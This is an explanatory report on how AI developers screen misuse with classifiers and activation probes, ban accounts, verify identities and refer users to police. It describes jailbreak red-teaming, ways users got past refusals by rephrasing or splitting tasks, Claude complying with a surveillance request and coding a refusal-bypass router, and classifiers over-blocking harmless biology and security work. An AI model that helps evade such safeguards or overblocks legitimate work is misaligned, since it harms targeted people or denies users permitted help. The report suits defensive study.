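Keeping the classifier separate from the main model lets the developer retrain it without changing the main model, and make it stricter or looser by moving the threshold. The developer can also choose whether a flag leads to a refusal, an answer that stops partway, or a reply from a weaker model. The classifiers described here read text, and developers screen images mostly by other methods.

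### What the classifier reads

A classifier that reads only the request can stop an exchange before the main model starts to answer, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. One that reads only the answer lacks the context to tell whether "About forty minutes, then turn it over" comes from a recipe or from harmful instructions.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

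*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement, called an "exchange classifier", that reads the request and the answer together. It scores the request first, then updates the score every few tokens (words or parts of words) as the main model produces its answer. It can therefore stop an answer that starts out harmless at the point where it turns dangerous.

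The team compared the two designs by red-teaming, which means asking people to attack a safeguard to find its weaknesses. The attackers looked for a single method that would produce detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The attackers found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The new rate is about half the old one, but even at the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced only about four such methods, so some of the improvement may be luck.

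### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" in the name is a set of plain-language rules for what the classifier should allow and block. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Anthropic uses the rules to generate synthetic conversations, some acceptable and some not, and fine-tunes a fairly small model to tell them apart. Synthetic examples are useful because few real users ask for help with a chemical weapon. The acceptable examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because if chemistry appeared only in harmful conversations, the classifier would learn to block harmless chemistry conversations too.

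A developer can also correct the classifier by rewriting its rules. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, so a user who asked about a lab result might get a reply from a weaker model. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules to detail which harmless uses were exempt, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and professional research with dangerous uses, but did not report how many more the classifier now misses.

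### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses less computing power in front of it. This first classifier scores all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage doesn't lead to a refusal, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive.

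The cost of a two-stage system is

c₁ + f·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, f is the share of traffic that it passes on, and c₂ is the cost of running the second stage on everything. With illustrative figures of c₁ = 1% of the main model's computing power, f = 5% and c₂ = 25%, the total is 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%. Running the second stage on all traffic would cost 25%, about eleven times as much.

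The first stage has to read everything, so it soon accounts for most of the compute. In the team's first two-stage system, the smaller model used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the larger model on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage used 0.33 units and the second used 0.10. The first stage therefore accounted for 77% of the total, which is the share the team reports. Any further large saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

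Screening in two stages can lower costs, but it misses more harmful exchanges than either stage does separately. When several safeguards can each block a request, a harmful one has to get past all of them. In a two-stage system, the second stage checks only what the first one flags, so a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. Suppose the first stage misses 5% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 10% of those that reach it. The system then misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5% of harmful exchanges.

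A second stage reduces false positives, because both stages have to flag an exchange before the service blocks it. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly flags 1% of those, the service blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

A sensitive first stage usually reduces misses enough to justify the extra computation. In another illustrative case, if the first stage passed on 10% of traffic and missed only 1% of harmful exchanges, the computation used for screening would rise from 2.25% to 3.5%, and the share of harmful exchanges missed overall would fall from 14.5% to 10.9%. Nearly all the remaining misses would come from the second stage.

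### Activation probes

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. These normally serve only to produce the next token. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

- **h** is the list of activations at one token.
- **w** is a list of the same length, which the probe learns from labelled examples. It sets how much each activation counts towards or against harm.
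- **w·h** is the result of multiplying each activation by its entry in w and adding up the products.
- **b** is a constant, also learned, that shifts the total up or down.
- **σ** is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- **p** is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

Suppose a probe reads only two activations, h = (2, 1), with weights w = (1.5, −1) and bias b = −1. The sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. A real probe does the same calculation with many thousands of activations.

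A probe adds almost no computation, because the main model has already computed the internal activations that the probe reads. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

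Training a probe to work during an answer is hard because the label covers the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often begins with harmless sentences. Ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those sentences too. The team's method gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. It also averages the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a flag.

On about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges, the probe caught almost as many attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, but flagged more harmless science questions. The two made somewhat different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes some exchanges to the Haiku classifier. The system judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the Haiku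 classifier's (45%).

### What Anthropic measured

The table compares the four designs in the paper. All the red-teaming concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
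| Two stages | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Screening now takes much less computing power than it used to, and this drop is well established. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the main model's computing power when it guards Claude Opus 4.

The refusal figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage, which flagged roughly one in 110 of those exchanges. Anthropic describes the resulting 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the team's own build of the older pair refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop did not come from the new design, and adding the probe slightly increased refusals. The 0.05% is a share of all queries, and the paper doesn't report how many of the flagged ones were dangerous. Very few people ask for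 help with such weapons, so nearly all were probably false positives, which would mean close to 500 per million queries.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. No attack method got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. The team would have expected to find about two vulnerabilities at the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, so finding one is very weak evidence that the final system is more robust.

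Determined attackers still defeat deployed classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 calls jailbreaking the model's cyber safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

### Where Google's probes failed

Requests about computer intrusion are harder to classify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful cyber requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the user's side of the conversation. The table compares a simple probe, the probe the team selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to act as a classifier.

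| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Short, ordinary requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long, ordinary requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Harmful inputs missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
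| Very long requests | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that become harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New jailbreaks written by AI | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe failed on long inputs because it averages its score over every token. The ordinary long inputs in the test had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. In an input that long, a harmful request of 100 tokens would account for about 0.01% of the score. The selected probe takes the highest score from any short stretch of text, so surrounding material can't dilute that score.

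Taking the highest score can lead the probe to flag long harmless texts, because they give it many chances to make a mistake. One of the team's variants missed none of the long harmful requests but flagged 82% of the long harmless ones. Training a probe directly on long inputs worked about as well but took 22 times the resources.

Even with a better design, Google's selected probe missed about twice as many harmful inputs as Gemini did, both in conversations and among new jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that a model's internal state is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final answer. That may be true of Anthropic's own probe, which reads every layer and follows the answer as well as the request. Google's probes read one layer and only the request, and their results are a reason not to rely on a probe alone.

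Google also used two stages, but its first stage, a probe, can both clear inputs with very low scores and flag those with very high ones. It leaves the uncertain inputs in between to Gemini. When Gemini handled 8% of inputs, the combination had a lower overall error than either had separately. The combination could still have a lower error than Gemini at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

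That overall error weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but a developer more worried about misses might prefer a different probe. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini.

### Which harms the classifiers cover

Developers have built their strongest classifiers for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Besides the system above, Anthropic developed a nuclear weapons classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also screens for biological weapons in two stages, but its first stage checks only whether the subject is biology.

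Anthropic later launched Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, a much wider range of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is far more often than the 0.05% of queries in the earlier test, although a session can contain many queries. Anthropic accepted more false positives partly because users who trigger a classifier still get an answer from a weaker model.

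The cyber classifiers are meant to block ransomware, other malicious software and the removal of stolen data, all of which can be used for extortion. They also block penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work here differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation, and a classifier can rarely confirm either from the text. The company also deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin".

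Coverage also depends on the model. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic noted that its older Opus 4.6 had no cyber safeguards that blocked requests. A criminal who doesn't need the strongest model can choose one with weaker screening.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had just launched classifiers for conventional weapons, covering high-yield explosives and weapons development. It had found people in Yemen, Russia and China using Claude to work on software for weapons, including a guided rocket and a drone swarm. In the Yemeni case, its existing safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. Anthropic did not report how accurate the new classifiers are. They might flag someone planning a large bomb, but they might not flag a question about when a student union is busiest, because it doesn't mention explosives or weapons development.

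Companies disclose much less about fraud. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 excludes scams from the cyber classifiers unless they involve malicious software or another cyber element, so the classifiers cover an email that installs spyware but not a romance scam. The company says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't specify which. Claude sent millions of messages in the dating-app fraud despite whatever screening applied.

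Published results on violence between individuals mostly describe the main model rather than the classifiers that screen its requests and answers. Anthropic tests how Claude responds to requests involving targeted violence and violent extremism, but with the real-time probes and other production safeguards switched off. Across 16 kinds of harm, Fable 5.1 answered 94.7% of single harmful requests safely through the API and 99.5% on Claude's own website, where the company adds safety instructions. Through the API, the model did worse than its predecessor in some areas, including targeted violence. These figures don't show how many of the remaining failures a classifier would catch. OpenAI evidently screens for violence, since its automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, but its description of the process gives no error rates.

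### Harms without distinctive content

This coverage is uneven partly because some harms are much easier to recognise in text. Very few people have an innocent reason to want detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, so a developer can block those instructions whoever is asking. A scammer's message may say only "I can't stop thinking about you. When can we meet?", which an honest person could also write.

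A classifier that reads only the text can't tell whether a scammer or a shy student asked for a message. A more capable classifier wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show whether the sender is who they claim to be or will later ask for money.

Cheap screening by subject doesn't work well here either because love, money and work, unlike biology, make up a large part of what people discuss with a chatbot. If the first stage in the earlier cost example had to send 60% of traffic to the second stage instead of 5%, the cost would rise from 2.25% to 16%, and the second stage would still lack the facts it needed.

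Anthropic had the same difficulty with a buyer in Moscow who used Claude to obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers while hiding the goods' destination. The requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers seemed "individually mundane".

Violence is harder for classifiers to screen than nerve agents but easier than scams. A classifier can find violent conversations far more easily than it can identify the few dangerous people among the many users who have them.

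A classifier that screens live answers has to score each one within moments, using only the current conversation. There is often more evidence of misuse across several conversations, as when one account sends the same declaration of love to 300 people. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline, when no user is waiting for a reply. These can't take back an answer, but they can flag the account involved.

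## How developers find and remove accounts used for crime

Some accounts used for crime make requests that look ordinary. The Moscow buyer who hid where goods were going asked Claude for tender documents, and the Cambodian scammers behind the fake law firms asked ChatGPT mostly for translations. Anthropic also found an Iranian threat actor (a person or group that a security team has identified as using a service to do harm) that asked for web pages in small, harmless-looking pieces. Some of the pieces fit together to make a fake login page that collected passwords.

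A single request like these is weak evidence, but many together can provide stronger evidence. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a criminal buyer, and each request on the account is 1.5 times as likely to come from such a buyer as from an honest one. If the requests were independent evidence, thirty of them would multiply the odds by about 190,000 (1.5³⁰), making it nearly two to one that the account is criminal. The real increase in the odds is much smaller, because an honest importer also makes many of these requests together. The Moscow buyer's account contained more direct evidence, because the buyer had used Claude to write briefings that told a director how the purchases would evade European trade controls.

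### From first signal to ban

An investigation usually starts with a signal from the developer's own detection systems, and sometimes with a tip. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after researchers at the project All Eyes on Wagner contacted it. Anthropic describes its methods more fully for propaganda and surveillance cases than for theft cases, though the same team investigates both.

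Investigators then look for other accounts and websites that the same people control. In September 2025 they noticed several news sites publishing almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. About 70 seemingly independent sites shared one hosting setup, which led investigators to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency that apparently sold political influence.

Working out what users want is harder, because clues such as language and working hours are better evidence of where people are than of what they intend. OpenAI examined a few accounts used to draft emails to US officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China, not the traditional ones normal in Hong Kong, and worked mostly during mainland office hours. Even after a long investigation, Anthropic had only low confidence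 that someone recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of it.

When investigators are sure enough, they ban every account they can link to the operation. One person in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts, using a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Such a regular pattern could also help investigators find other accounts. Anthropic expects the people behind the operation to try again and has built ways to detect them by their behaviour.

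Developers also share what they find, because each one sees only the part of a crime that involves its own models. In the dating-app fraud, Claude held the conversations while other models suggested replies and edited profile pictures. Anthropic gave the relevant details to the companies that made those models, and told Apple and Google how the apps had passed app-store review. After the ShinyHunters intrusions, it also contacted government authorities and victims.

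Developers can find abusive accounts through tips from rivals. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban, which led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya, 50 at a time. This is the only case in Anthropic's September 2026 report that the company traces to a tip from another AI developer, so useful tips may still be fairly rare.

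These investigations can account for only a small part of all bans. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, and software presumably made most of those decisions. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so it doesn't measure how many accounts were used for crime. Most people who lost an account never appealed. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of the number of appeals. That rate may be low because the bans were accurate or because reviewers were reluctant to reverse them.

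### What 832 banned accounts showed

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. For each one, the researchers summarised what the user had done, identified each technique and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

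| What the user got AI to help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware and related tools | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most users, then, wanted help preparing an attack, and far fewer used AI to move around inside a network they had already entered.

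The team also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Because the ratings are added rather than multiplied, someone who builds working malware can score highly even with no known victim. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

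Security teams have traditionally treated technical skill as a sign of danger, because only experts could carry an attack from the first break-in to the theft. Skill was a poor guide to risk here. Its correlation with the risk score, after skill was removed from that score, was 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation in risk. The number of techniques a user tried was no better a guide.

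Guru and colleagues think the most dangerous users now stand out by how much of the attack they hand over to AI. The only user they mention with the maximum score of 100 ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. That user's 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk users, but AI agents combined them and carried them out with little human help. An agent can supply skill that its user lacks, and in the second half of the year, more low- and mid-skilled users asked for help with live operations.

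Users who got AI to help them move around inside a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users, which made this the best single marker of high risk. But the scoring gives that kind of activity a lot of weight, so the link is at least partly a result of how the team built the score. The study also covered only one year, so it can't show that skill was a better guide to risk before AI, although that is a reasonable guess.

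Banned accounts are also a biased sample. They include only people Anthropic caught, and the team chose accounts with enough detail to classify. Anyone who used Claude briefly, hid their purpose well or preferred another company's model is missing. A detection system that is good at recognising malware will find a lot of people writing malware. The 67.3% therefore applies to these accounts, not to all hackers who use AI. The weak link between skill and risk could also be partly a product of the sample, if the most skilled and dangerous users were the best at escaping detection.

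### Where refusals and bans fell short

In September 2026 Anthropic admitted that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against three linked surveillance operations by Chinese police and state security. In one, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for the authorities to target. In another, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian who built the fake login page, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent once the user broke the work into smaller tasks.

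A ban can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The consultant had removed a warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Closing the account ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not affect the platform, which runs on local computers with local models. The weapons developers in Yemen had also already built simulation software that worked without Claude.

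People who lose an account can often get another, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

The platform was also hard to investigate because it sent requests through a service with zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store the content of conversations. Businesses have good reason to want this when they handle medical records or trade secrets, but it prevents investigators from looking for patterns across conversations.

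Resellers cause another difficulty because one account may serve many people. Anthropic found a single account passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. An investigator who assumed that one person wrote all the requests would mix up the customers' purposes. Banning the account cuts off all of them, but any of them can go to another reseller.

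When someone steals a key, the owner's account can also contain a mix of criminal and honest requests. The politically motivated hacker who relied on stolen keys spread requests across several of them, so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

Users can also take a refused request to a competitor's model. The virology platform automatically sent more permissive models the prompts that Claude would reject. Claude wrote much of the code for this feature, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals. In a similar case at OpenAI, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

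Operations still lose time and money when they are banned, and some bans come early enough to prevent harm. Anthropic removed the French agency's account before its network of news sites had gained a real audience. The total amount of crime that bans prevent is much harder to estimate, because a developer usually can't track people after they leave its service.

### Checking who the user is

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back as someone else. Anthropic may ask for a physical government photo ID and a live selfie, and for a registration number if the user represents an organisation, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It can require a check when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. OpenAI requires organisations to verify an identity document for API access, and each document can verify only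 one organisation every 90 days, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026). One document can therefore verify about four organisations a year, which hinders anyone who needs thousands of accounts.

Identity checks are a smaller obstacle for professional criminals, who can use other people's documents. The intruder who attacked hotel booking companies had already gotten past identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces. Checks also don't stop someone from using a stolen key, since the key's owner may have passed the check honestly.

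The main objection to these checks is privacy. Persona, an outside company that OpenAI also uses for age checks, collects and holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on them, and uses them only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations. But its privacy policy also covers templates of a user's facial geometry, which may count as biometric data under US state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The Miami Herald points out that people can change a password after a data breach, but not their face. Anthropic's spokesperson did not say when Persona deletes the material, and the company has not explained in detail what causes it to flag an account.

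Publishing a list of the triggers would help people avoid them, but secrecy means that a user who has done nothing wrong may have to hand over a passport without knowing why. An Anthropic spokesperson told the technology news site TechCrunch that the requirement applied to a "small subset of users", according to The Next Web. Attaching a legal name to the account is still a lot to ask of someone who has discussed their health or marriage with a chatbot.

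### Reserving riskier abilities for verified users

Classifiers struggle to tell authorised security work from an attack, so developers also use identity checks to decide which users get fewer refusals. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access to advanced cyber abilities "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

OpenAI now does this through a programme called Daybreak, which has two levels above ordinary access. The table shows how these levels apply to three of OpenAI's models.

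| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Before granting extra access, OpenAI reviews each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. Approved users must then turn it on, may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass the access on to customers. Some safeguards remain even at the highest level of access.

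Anthropic's equivalent is its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* describes three levels of access, up from one. Anyone can ask Claude to review code, fix known flaws or sort through security alerts, but a professional may need approval for authorised break-in tests or for checking whether a flaw can be exploited.

In April 2026 OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its cyber tools, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A wider programme helps more defenders find flaws before criminals do, but it also creates more privileged accounts for criminals to steal. Anthropic has seen groups trying to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes. Since 1 September 2026,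 OpenAI has required individual members of its programme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which is much harder to steal than a password, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

A programme with narrow access disadvantages people who work outside an institution. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Red, which OpenAI currently reserves for approved organisations, with a few exceptions. An independent researcher may be as careful as a large security company, and a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the strongest model more than a consultant does. But OpenAI can check a company's registration and hold its administrators responsible for who uses the tool, which is harder with someone working alone.

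Verification confirms a person's identity and, at best, their job, but not what they will do next. The intruder who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards from companies they were also extorting might have had a convincing application.

Anthropic has concluded that trusted programmes are also the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology abilities, because the same work can lead to a medicine or a poison. The approach suits abilities that fairly few professionals need. It does little to stop romance scams or someone planning a shooting, because a developer can hardly limit everyday uses such as translating, writing flirtatious messages or looking up a student union's opening hours to verified users.

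## When a developer tells the police about a user

Banning a dangerous user keeps them off one service, but they may still hurt someone. If a user has threatened to kill a former partner, the developer can also tell the police, who can find the user, warn the target and look for weapons. But a developer can mistake fiction for a real threat, and the police may then go to the home of someone who was writing a thriller.

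United States law mostly lets the company decide whether to tell the police about a user. Technology companies generally can't share private conversations without a judge's permission, except in cases of child-exploitation images or an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article. The emergency exception allows a report but doesn't require one, and it doesn't cover every user who seems troubling.

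### From an automated flag to a referral

OpenAI published its procedure for ChatGPT in April 2026. Software first selects cases by using classifiers, blocklists and other tools to look for signs of planned violence in users' messages and behaviour. After the Las Vegas explosion, the company also set up AutoInvestigator, an internal channel that alerts staff when a user seems to be moving towards something more frightening.

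A trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages in context and can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on. When a developer bans a user for violence, it usually takes no further action.

OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases more deeply, with staff assessing the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI's description of this process doesn't list the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much weight staff give to a named target or access to a gun.

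Judging whether a threat is credible takes research. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, says his team considers where the user lives, what they have posted before (including on other platforms), and whether they seem able to carry out the threat. A chatbot developer may have no posts to check, but it has the conversation. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team and before that Google, says a real threat is in some ways easier to recognise in a chat than in a search query, which may be only three words long.

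OpenAI had a similar procedure before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In October 2025, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* described human reviewers who could report an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI later changed how much evidence they needed. In a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, it said its criteria now allowed for a user who never discusses the "target, means, and timing" of an attack but may still pose an imminent risk.

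OpenAI did not answer when a broadcaster asked exactly when it had changed its criteria for reporting users to police, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the new criteria came in before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. After the shooting, Sam Altman promised to recheck earlier flagged cases and report any that met the new criteria, according to *OpenAI faces pressure after Canadian shooting, pledges safety overhaul* (2026).

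The word "imminent" is still in the policy, so a user who seems to be planning an attack for next year may not meet the threshold for telling the police.

### What other developers disclose

Anthropic publishes less about how it decides to report someone. The enforcement measures it describes range from a warning to terminating access. On a separate page, it says it may give user information to a government if it believes there is an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death.

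Anthropic's consumer privacy policy, which doesn't cover business and API accounts, appears to allow more disclosure. Since July 2026 it has let Anthropic share conversations with the police on a "good faith belief", without a court order, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company's promise to wait for a warrant except in emergencies is stronger than the policy, but that the policy, not the promise, is binding. Anthropic may intend to follow the stricter rule, but users would be better protected if both documents contained it.

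Anthropic also publishes half-yearly counts of its child-abuse reports and of legal requests from governments. These apparently don't include the number of users it reported to the police over violence.

Google's policy on government requests allows the company to share data if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious injury. Meta says in the rules for its social networks that it works with the police when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm. xAI's privacy policy has a more general clause about sharing data to protect people's safety. None of these documents explains how a flagged chatbot conversation would reach the police, and none of the three companies seems to publish how many such referrals it makes.

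### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI reported that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

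Marple says that during his time at OpenAI, the investigations team mostly contacted the police about child-exploitation material, which federal law required it to report. Referrals over violence have therefore probably increased a lot since then, though nobody outside the company can say when or by how much.

OpenAI also now seems to contact the police about dangerous users far more often than governments send it emergency requests. It received 28 such requests in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

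OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to news reports about two cases, one involving a farmer in Brazil and the other a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Waldvogel and De Vynck appear to describe the Florida case, from court documents, in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*. A man had allegedly told ChatGPT repeatedly since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which alerted the local police in May. They identified the woman, learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts since they separated, and arrested him.

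Both cases seem to predate the third quarter. The Brazilian police made their arrest on 19 June. BBC News Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a hijo y fue arrestado* (2026) dates what is apparently the Florida referral to August, but according to the police affidavit, the FBI passed it on in May. The cases show that a referral can lead police to someone worth investigating, but not how the 200 turned out.

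OpenAI's safety report, due in early 2027, may fill some of these gaps. OpenAI promises anonymised examples and "relevant data", with a new edition every six months, but has not committed to breaking down referrals by country or giving the number of accounts it banned. The most useful figure would be how often the police found a real danger, which OpenAI may not know unless the police tell it.

### The farmer in Brazil

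A 36-year-old man in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo exchanged messages with ChatGPT for nearly two months about what police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that police accused him of wanting to avoid paying child support. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. State police arrested him on 19 June, three days after the ministry's cybercrime unit passed the case on. They had given it priority because they believed he meant to kill the boy before 20 June.

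Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope at his property. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, said everything OpenAI had told them proved correct when they arrived. That seems too strong, because officers said the rope might show that the man was suicidal, and they were still waiting for forensic results. They were also still examining his phone to see whether he had contacted a hired killer, as he had allegedly told ChatGPT.

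The man spent 54 days in custody. The authorities released him on 13 August because the investigation was taking too long, but made him wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. By mid-September he faced no charges. He denies that he intended to hurt his son.

His lawyer, Pedro Paulo Pessi, says the man was talking nonsense to a chatbot and committed no crime. If that were a crime, Pessi argues, everyone would go to prison. The objection has some force because Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone starts to carry it out. But it is an argument against convicting the man, and police need much less evidence to check on a child than a court needs to convict. The 54 days are harder to justify, and the Brazilian authorities, not OpenAI, decided on them.

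OpenAI is more open to criticism for what it sent. Investigators received the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's report. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, said the full exchange would show whether the chatbot was reacting to the man or steering the conversation.

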